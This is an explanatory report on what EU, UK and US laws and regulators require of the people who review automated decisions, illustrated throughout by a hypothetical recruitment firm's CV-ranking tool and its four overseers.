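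A task description alone proves little about an overseer's authority, so an inspector would want to see what happened when somebody used that authority. The number of overrides is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As the EDPS acknowledges, such agreement could reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. DLA Piper makes the same point about systems with almost no overrides. An inspector would learn more from a record showing that an overseer stopped the ranker for three hours in May, that a client complained about the delay, and that the firm backed the overseer.

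A well-trained clerk assigned as an overseer might need a manager's consent for every override. Requiring a second opinion is acceptable in itself. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. A consent rule could also stop an overseer from moving applicants up or down out of prejudice.

The rule can discourage the clerk from correcting the ranker because it applies only when they disagree. The clerk can accept a rank with one click, but to change it must submit a request, give a reason and wait. Sterz and colleagues expect that requiring a report after each override would also discourage overrides, because overseers who doubt they could explain one well may decide against it. A clerk who is sure that the forklift driver belongs in the top 50, but can't say exactly why, will probably leave the ranking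 unchanged.

If the rejection goes out before the manager responds, the clerk can only suggest an override. If the system holds the rejection until then, the clerk can at least keep a mistake from reaching the applicant. In both cases the manager decides whether to override, so the firm should count the manager as an overseer, with the competence and training that this requires. It would be simpler to let the clerk's overrides take effect at once and have the manager review a sample of both overrides and acceptances afterwards. This review would also help the manager notice if a clerk accepts everything.

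A lack of authority may affect how people see their own part in an outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a choice. Their view was reasonable if Sterz and colleagues are right that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what makes a person morally responsible. On that account, a firm that withholds authority from the clerk can't fairly blame the clerk for the rankings, although Sterz and colleagues caution against applying their definition to legal responsibility.

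### Support

Unlike competence, training and authority, which the overseer has, support must come continuously from the firm. In its report, the EDPS takes a very broad view of what oversight depends on, starting with stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours. It also asks for enough time for each review, since confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The checklist adds a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and cool-down periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

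An authority could hardly read all of this into the words "necessary support". Fair wages are mainly a matter for employment law. Time is different, because without it an overseer can't use their competence, training or authority. Because each overseer has 300 applications a day, an inspector would probably ask the firm about time first.

Support also means a reasonable response when something goes wrong. If an overseer misses an alert, the EDPS wants the organisation to ask why there were so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help before asking what the overseer was doing. The checklist calls for organisations to analyse the underlying causes of each failure and include the lessons in training. This benefits the organisation too, because overseers who expect to be blamed have a reason not to report mistakes.

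Overseers also need a job that people can keep doing well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer again and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. One said the format of the answers had led them back into old grading habits, although they knew their task was oversight.

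On reflection, participants in the study by Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on answers where the AI seemed likely to be wrong or a mistake would do the most harm, such as tests with zero or full marks and those of students about to fail. When they designed their ideal screens on paper, all four groups included ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, which would be inappropriate in a recruitment firm.

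Faas and colleagues combine these findings with SMART, a model from work psychology, to produce twelve points for designers to consider. SMART describes good work as stimulating, with room for mastery and autonomy, contact with others, and tolerable demands. A screen designed this way for the ranker might show borderline applicants in a separate area, let overseers choose the order of their work, and show how their corrections have changed the final list.

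The evidence for these ideas is thin. The participants were between 20 and 32 years old, the task was a short exercise, and nobody measured whether the new screens would help people catch more errors. Some of the participants' wishes could do harm. Two groups wanted the AI to have a friendly character, but Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a human-like AI may increase bias. The workshops do show that even people who know the subject can misunderstand the job of overseer when nobody explains how it differs from doing the work themselves. An hour's briefing on the difference would support them at little expense.

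### How free is the firm to organise oversight?

Article 26(3), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, leaves staffing largely to the deployer. The firm may therefore employ four full-time overseers or eight part-time ones, let them work from home, and divide the applications by vacancy or by language. It might also argue that it alone may decide how many overseers to employ and how much time to give them.

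The deployer's freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", so it covers how the deployer carries out those measures. If the provider's instructions require a person to check every rejection, the deployer can choose who does it and at what time of day, but it can't skip any. It also can't assign someone without the necessary qualities, because paragraph 3 would then cancel paragraph 2. The text in Eduverse also preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, including employment law.

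The firm has the most freedom where the instructions don't specify how much to check. It might then have its overseers read a sample. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that it usually uncovers mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no check. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and a higher sampling rate where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The firm could catch more mistakes before they take effect by holding each day's rejections until the overseers have finished the sample. If they found a pattern, such as low ranks for all the Greek CVs, they could keep holding the whole group's rejections.

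Better staffing has limits as a remedy, however. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm is poorly designed, and an organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks. If the four overseers had to correct every third rank, hiring four more would be the wrong response.

### Overseers who do not want to intervene

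A person can have all the qualities in Article 26(2) and still fail to correct the system's errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often sent debt notices when the two differed. The EDPS reports that staff had the power and understanding, at least in theory, to override wrong notices. But management set targets that put volume before accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

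The framework of Gaube and colleagues covers this problem. They include willingness in an overseer's capability to intervene, alongside authority and skills. Willingness covers how much risk people tolerate and how responsible they feel. They also include coordination with others and situation awareness, which is a correct understanding of what is happening now. An overseer may know the ranker thoroughly but not know that this morning's upload lost the second page of every CV. The overseer has to learn that by monitoring the system, because no course can teach it.

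Gaube and colleagues treat the feasibility of an intervention as a separate matter. An overseer may be willing and able to rank every applicant for a vacancy by hand, but probably won't if it takes two days and the client expects a shortlist tonight. The firm can help by agreeing longer deadlines with its clients.

Article 26(2) requires competence, training, authority and support, but not willingness. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to the law's focus on actions rather than subjective intentions, and suggest that the Act's penalties encourage compliance anyway. Levitina would like organisations to adopt criteria for human reviewers' moral character as well as their competence and knowledge. It is hard to see how a recruitment firm would test moral character, or defend the result to an employee who failed.

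The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when the company had only implied what those interests were. If people adapt to their employer like this, the employer's targets matter more than the overseer's character. The requirement for "support" in Article 26(2) can cover those targets. If an overseer misses a quota every time they stop to correct a ranking, the firm is not giving them the support they need.

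Another approach, which Johann Laux calls institutionalised distrust, is to design the work on the assumption that some overseers will be biased or self-interested. The EDPS discusses his proposal, which includes rotating people through oversight roles and having several of them decide together. At the firm, two overseers could read the same 20 applications each day without seeing each other's decisions, and a third could look into the differences. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. If all four overseers have absorbed clients' preference for younger applicants, their decisions will match and the daily comparison won't reveal the bias.

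## When does EU law treat a human check as real?

The AI Act's oversight duties start in December 2027, but the recruitment firm already has a legal reason to care about what its four overseers do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job application can have such an effect, and a recital of the GDPR gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

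According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Article 22 allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

A firm needs none of these exceptions if the decision has meaningful human involvement. This means that a person takes a substantial part in the decision, so it is not solely automated. The rule gives firms a good reason to involve people, but also a reason to give someone a token role and call the result a human decision.

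### The regulators' test

Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in February 2018, set a test for when human involvement counts. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes that test. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

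It is clear that an overseer who confirms 300 rejections a day without opening an application fails this test, and that one who opens the forklift driver's application, finds the licence on page two and moves him up passes. The guidelines give a similar example, in which a person considers a system's recommendation along with other factors before deciding.

The difficult case is an overseer who agrees with the ranker. "Actual influence" must mean that she would have changed the rank if the application had given her a reason to. Requiring her to change a certain number of ranks would force her to make good rankings worse. But the log entry may be the same whether she accepted a rank after careful reading or out of habit. The guidelines require organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of using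 the data. That assessment describes what the firm intends its overseers to do, but the courts have wanted to know more.

### SCHUFA and the score that settles the matter

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

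The Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the referring German court, banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

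In a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interprets the judgment as applying even when a person takes the final decision, if the outcome depends mainly on the score. That seems right, because otherwise every lender could escape the judgment by having an employee sign the refusals.

The consequences are awkward for the recruitment firm because it works for other employers. Suppose it sends a client the 20 highest-ranked applicants for a vacancy, and a manager at the client reads all 20 applications carefully before choosing whom to interview. The manager plays a real part in the decisions about those 20, but the ranking has already ruled out the applicant in 900th place, whose application the manager never sees. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the firm can hardly argue that its ranking was only preparation for the client's decision. Its overseers therefore have to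 review the ranking before the firm sends the shortlist, and they have to look at applicants who are not on it.

It remains unclear how heavily the third party must rely on the score to meet the "strongly" standard. The AEPD describes the third party as relying on it "in a decisive way", and the Court did not set a percentage. A high rate of agreement with the score is suspicious but not conclusive, because a bank might examine every low-scoring applicant carefully and still refuse nearly all of them. The firm could more simply check whether anyone ranked below 500th has ever received an invitation. If none has in six months and nobody opened those applications, the firm would struggle to show that its overseers had decided anything.

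### What Uber's and Ola's staff had really done

SCHUFA left open how a court should examine a company's claim that its own staff made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with that question eight months earlier, on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that a specialist team then investigated and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

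On paper, Uber's procedure looked better than many firms' procedures. It included specialists and a second opinion, much like the AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification. It failed because a company that relies on human involvement has to prove it, and describing a procedure does not prove what happened to a particular driver. If the forklift driver sued the recruitment firm, the firm would need more than an organisation chart with four overseers on it. It would have to show who had opened his application, what that person had looked at, and why the rejection stood.

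In the Ola case, the lower court had already found that no person took part when Ola deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips its system classed as invalid. The appeal also covered automatically generated fraud scores and earnings profiles, which Ola had to explain to the drivers. So a company can't protect itself by putting people at one visible point in the process, such as dismissal, if automated scores elsewhere affect how much work or money someone gets. At the recruitment firm, careful human decisions on the top 60 applications would not make up for an automatic filter that had removed 400 others before any recruiter saw them.

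An Austrian court ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority attributes the ruling to the Federal Administrative Court but gives a 2023 reference number from the Supreme Administrative Court. Training on automation bias is therefore relevant under the GDPR too, even though Article 22 doesn't mention training.

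More recent cases have been more about explanations than token reviewers. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced an automated decision about them. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate explanations to customers who asked why their credit card applications had been automatically rejected. Neither case was about whether a reviewer's work was genuine, but a firm can hardly explain to an applicant why the ranker put them in 900th place if its own overseers can't find out.

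The Dutch authority has also started to press a public body before any court has ruled. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised in October 2024 that government bodies may select people for checks automatically, without a specific law, if a person then assesses the case with meaningful human intervention. The bodies must also examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the Dutch tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules. This was a request rather than a fine, but the explanation attached to it, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, cites the regulator's own guidance on human intervention, which began as voluntary advice and is becoming a standard for its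 supervision.

### The Dutch questions

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft of the guidance in March 2025. Public bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics responded, and the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that some suggested further questions. The authority announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The final version kept the draft's four themes of people, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft is a set of questions rather than a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

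Several of the questions concern the information available to the reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. Her review adds something because she has information the algorithm did not have. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider other relevant factors.

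At the recruitment firm, this is a strong argument against a screen that shows only the score and the fields the ranker extracted from the CV. If the ranker missed the licence, those fields won't include it. The overseer needs the original CV, and perhaps permission to phone the applicant. The authority also cautions that a request for more information can be unpleasant for the recipient, so training should cover when to make one.

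Other questions deal with judgement that is hard to put into words. The draft gives the example of software that infers leadership qualities from a cover letter and gives an applicant a 9. An experienced recruiter interviews the applicant and isn't convinced, but starts to doubt that impression because a number seems more reliable than a feeling. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output and then compare the two. The human can also be wrong, and the authority warns of algorithmic aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm too little even when it is known to be more accurate. It also accepts that removing human prejudice can be a reason to use an algorithm.

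To illustrate authority, the draft describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an employee's poor performance. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system, despite perhaps having all the formal powers needed. A new overseer at the firm who doesn't know how to reopen a rejection is in the same position, even if her judgement is good.

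The authority also considers a check less meaningful if it comes only after the algorithm has produced a complete outcome, especially when nobody can tell how the algorithm reached it. A careful analysis can still count then. For the ranker, this is another reason to show the application before the rank, which the firm can do without new software by hiding a column.

Finally, the authority suggests ways for an organisation to test its own reviewers. The organisation can track complaints and count overrides, though override counts are only a starting point for further investigation. It can plant errors, as AESIA and the EDPS also recommend, or mix randomly chosen cases in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. But monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. In the Polish employment service, a trainer reportedly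 told advisers not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

### The Spanish criteria

The AEPD's guide is shorter and easier to apply to a single reviewer. It sets out four things to assess, but its terms can confuse readers who know the AI Act. It uses "competence" to mean the power to alter the outcome, which Article 26(2) of the AI Act calls "authority". The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision that was influenced by a prediction of reoffending. The officer's presence does not count as human involvement because the officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision.

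Second, reviewers need the preparation to assess the decision and the system in context. A doctor who reviews an automated diagnosis, for example, should work in the relevant specialty. Third, reviewers need to be independent and diligent. The AEPD looks for pressure not to disagree with the system, such as a limit on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or an organisation that has invested heavily in a system and doesn't want it questioned. Reviewers may also defer to the system without pressure, so the AEPD calls for continuous review of the process, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

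The fourth criterion is whether the reviewer has the means to act: a procedure that lets them intervene in time, the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time for each decision. If a system refuses someone a place on a flight, a correction after departure comes too late. The AEPD gives a clear-cut example of too little time, a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which works out at 21 pages a minute. Neither authority sets a minimum time, and the Dutch one expressly declines to because the right amount depends on the decision.

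The two sets of guidance overlap a good deal with the EDPS checklist. Their common weakness is that they mostly describe the conditions under which a person could make a difference. An overseer might have the power, the training, the original CV and ten minutes for each application, and still approve everything. The Amsterdam court's approach is a useful supplement because it looks at evidence of what the staff did. A firm that wants to be safe needs both working conditions that make a real check possible and records of enough individual cases to show that real checks took place.

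### Two laws with different questions

An overseer of the ranker may have to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the firm can't answer a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR by pointing to good oversight under the AI Act.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, whatever the software | High-risk AI systems, even if their output is not a decision about a person |
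| The main question | Did a person take a real part in this decision? | Can people oversee the system effectively, and has the deployer assigned suitable people? |
| If the human check is a sham | The decision is solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception and its safeguards apply | The organisation has failed in its oversight duty, even if this particular decision was correct |
| Start for recruitment tools | 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

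A firm could comply with one law and not the other. Suppose recruiters read every application in full and decide on each before they see its rank. Article 22 would not prevent this. But if nobody monitors how the ranker treats different groups, and nobody knows how to stop it, the firm would have a problem under the AI Act. Now suppose a skilled team continuously monitors the overall results and halts the ranker at the first sign of trouble, but rejections go out automatically. The AI Act might allow that, but under Article 22 those rejections would be solely automated decisions.

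### Can a human on the loop protect people better?

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass through, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process but isn't needed for it to run. They argue that the second arrangement may be better.

On this view, a person is in the loop if the system acts only with their approval, and on the loop if it gives them, say, 30 seconds to veto, although the two screens might look almost identical. Someone who must click "approve" is in the loop even if they click without thinking. Baum and Laux conclude that being in the loop does not guarantee oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A person can do that without taking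 part in every decision.

On this basis, they argue that Article 22 of the GDPR is naturally read as requiring a person in the decision process, which a rubber stamp can satisfy, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Well-run human-on-the-loop oversight may therefore protect people better than perfunctory human-in-the-loop review.

The claim is almost certainly true as stated, but it compares a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other. It also describes Article 22 only by its wording. Under the regulators' test, a rubber stamp doesn't count as human involvement, and Uber lost on much the same ground. The firm can't rely on the overseer being a gate in Baum and Laux's sense either. If she had to release the day's 1,000 rejections with one click, none would go out without her, but she would have considered nobody's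 data. The harder question is which arrangement works better with the same four people and the same working day.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the day's 1,200 ranks are badly wrong. If the overseers rush through all 1,200 and correct a fifth of the errors, they fix 12. If they examine only 240 applications, they have five times as long for each and might correct 60% of the errors they see. They would then fix 18 if the 240 contained half of the day's errors, but only about seven if the 240 were no better than a random sample, which would contain about 12 errors. On these assumptions, the on-the-loop arrangement fixes more errors only if someone can pick the fifth of the applications that contains more than a third of the errors.

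That is plausible when the errors have a common cause. If 40 of the 60 concern Greek CVs, someone who watches the overall results can pull out the whole group. It is much less plausible when the errors are scattered, for example a missed licence in one CV and a misread career break in another.

Baum and Laux also note that moving a person from in the loop to on the loop may make effective oversight harder, because watching a process that runs by itself requires sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. Long use of a system can also shape how people think. In their example, a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care comes to see danger the way the system does, which weakens the independent judgement that oversight depends on. The invented 60% could easily be too high after a year on the job.

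Article 22 protects each individual, which error totals don't reflect. If the firm fixes six more errors elsewhere, the applicant in 900th place still hasn't had a human decision. The Dutch authority argues for human involvement partly because a person can notice circumstances that the software's designers didn't anticipate. That argument is weak if only the number of wrong rejections matters, since a hurried reviewer won't notice those circumstances either. But the applicant has a claim to more than a good average, and at the very least needs a way to have a person look at their case.

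The two roles can coexist. Where one person has to hold both, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at another level. The firm could have three recruiters decide on rejections while the fourth watches the patterns and has the power to stop the ranker, though each of the three would then have 400 applications a day instead of 300. The argument for a human on the loop is a good criticism of how Article 22 is written, but it justifies no longer looking at individual applications only if the firm can find the likely errors and offers the remaining applicants a real appeal.

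### Article 22 has not changed yet

If the firm let the ranker send rejections by itself today, it would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The most promising one applies when automation is necessary for entering into a contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically to produce a shortlist. It is debatable whether 1,200 applications a day is enough, particularly for a firm that already employs four people to look at them.

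The Commission wants to make this exception easier to use. In November 2025 it proposed changes to the GDPR in a data package separate from the AI amendments adopted in July 2026. Under the proposal, a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The firm could no longer fail the necessity test merely because its recruiters were able to do the work. The proposal would also change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a statement of when organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

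The member states seem to have agreed in part. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, again includes a right not to be subject to such decisions. But its recitals still seem to include the point that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take. If that point survives, the contract exception will widen even though the form of the right stays the same.

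None of this is law. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can begin only once the Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament's position in February 2027. Until the institutions agree and the changes take effect, the firm has to justify automatic rejections under the existing wording or have its overseers take a real part in each one.

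## What do regulators outside the EU ask of human reviewers?

The United Kingdom has already made a change much like the one the Commission wants for Article 22 of the GDPR. It kept its own version of the regulation, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. An organisation can now usually leave a significant decision to a machine if it provides safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

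The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which the Act defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. Its only guidance is that anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

### The United Kingdom: a real check for every applicant

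The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what it expects of the person involved in automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March. The reviewer should look at the decision early enough to affect it and have the discretion and authority to change it. Reviewers also need training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and they should take the underlying data into account.

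Most of this resembles the EU guidance. The draft is stricter on one point, which is that the reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions about people outside the sample go unreviewed. The EDPS accepts sampling at high volumes, although its advice was about oversight in general rather than about when a decision stops being solely automated. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

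The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, reports that most employers it spoke to believed their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, and they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications.

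In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One recruitment round can therefore include both solely automated rejections and decisions based on a person's assessment.

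The recruitment firm could easily end up in the same position if it moved to London with its 1,200 applications a day and four overseers. An overseer working eight hours without a break would have 96 seconds to give each applicant a meaningful check. The ICO does not say whether that is enough. But if 96 seconds is too short to read a CV, weigh it against the rank and record a reason, the firm would need more overseers or fewer applications. A duty to check everyone therefore limits caseload even without a numerical cap.

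The firm can instead admit that its rejections are automated and apply the safeguards. It must then tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this intervention, which comes after the decision and at the applicant's request, from human involvement in making the decision. The reviewer needs much the same training and authority in both cases. For an intervention, the reviewer should also have the original facts and must consider any new evidence from the applicant. The firm has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

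This could greatly reduce the overseers' work. If the firm rejected 1,100 people a day and three in a hundred asked for a review, each overseer would have about eight cases a day and nearly an hour for each. But no person would ever look at the cases of the other 97% of rejected applicants, and those who ask may not be the ones the ranker treated worst. The forklift driver has little reason to complain unless he learns that the software found no licence. The draft partly addresses this by requiring an explanation of the particular decision, which should include the factors behind it.

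The ICO also wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions on request, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. However, few changes could just mean that few people asked.

None of this guidance is final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The ICO's *Technology* page had listed the final version for winter 2026. In November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow.

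### California: a reviewer can take the tool outside the rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) defines the technology it regulates partly by the role of the human reviewer. Its rules cover software that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the test for human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

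Under these rules, a firm whose recruiters meet this test is not using automated decision-making technology, so it has a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do, as it would under Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission takes the opposite approach to high-risk status under the AI Act, where the four overseers do not change how the law classifies the ranker.

The second part of the test should catch the worst exaggerations. An overseer who sees only a score and clicks "reject" has not analysed any other relevant information, and the CV is surely relevant. The test is weaker on working conditions, since it doesn't cover how much time a reviewer has or pressure from managers to agree with the system. It requires knowledge but doesn't prescribe a training course, although lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to train their reviewers.

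The same lawyers expect relatively senior people to do the reviewing, because reviewers need explicit authority to make or alter decisions. But the firm can give an ordinary recruiter the power to change any ranking, and it would be impractical for its directors to review 1,200 applications a day.

California's CPPA narrowed these rules considerably before adopting them. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, Governor Gavin Newsom had urged caution to avoid stifling the industry, and the final text reflects such concerns. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) shows that it deleted draft language on evaluating the need for human involvement from the risk assessments businesses must conduct for certain uses of data. It also dropped a requirement that businesses identify certain policies,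 procedures and training for automated tools, and now says only that they "may consider" putting these in place.

If a tool falls under the rules, people generally have a right to opt out of its use for significant decisions. *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists exceptions to this right. One applies if the business offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another covers hiring decisions, so a business using a recruitment tool may not have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal.

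Under the appeal rules, the reviewer must consider what the applicant submits and may look at other sources, according to another article in the National Law Review. The reviewer must also know how to interpret the output of the system that made the decision and have the authority to change the result. The business has 10 business days to tell the applicant that it has received the appeal, but this deadline does not limit the reviewer's workload.

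The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims writes in *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* that businesses must comply with the automated decision rules from 1 January 2027.

### Colorado: a human review if it is commercially reasonable

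Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, still includes human review. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains the fullest definition of a reviewer in any of these laws. The deployer designates a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and must consider the relevant primary evidence available. They also need enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it, and the main factors behind it. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does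 not default to the system output".

That last condition deals with automation bias more directly than the AI Act does. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, whereas in Colorado a reviewer who gives in to it has not carried out a meaningful review. Proving that a reviewer gave in will be hard, because a high rate of agreement with the ranker could also reflect careful work. The requirement to consider primary evidence, presumably the original CV in the forklift driver's case, is easier to check.

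Colorado's law is also broader than California's. It covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, and the Act expressly mentions ranking. The law would therefore still apply to the recruitment firm even if its recruiters read every application. Software companies must supply instructions for human review where applicable, so the firm would not have to devise its procedure from scratch.

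The right to review is narrower than the definition. A person can request a review only after an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, and the deployer has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This phrase is the closest either provision comes to addressing workload, but it seems to favour the deployer. A firm with 1,100 rejections a day might argue that reviewing every case in which someone asks isn't commercially reasonable. If that argument succeeds, applicants to the firms that reject the most people will have the weakest protection.

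The Act requires the state attorney general to adopt rules on these consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and those rules could clarify what "commercially reasonable" means. The attorney general also enforces the Act. For actions that start before 2030, a firm first gets 60 days' notice to cure the violation, if it can be cured, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Act gives applicants no new right to sue.

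### Federal agencies in the United States and Canada

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets rules for US government agencies but does not bind private employers. The rules concern high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. An agency that let a ranking system decide which job applicants to reject would probably be using high-impact AI.

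The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the people who operate the system have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be periodic. Agencies must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. Where appropriate, people affected by the system should have access to timely human review and an appeal.

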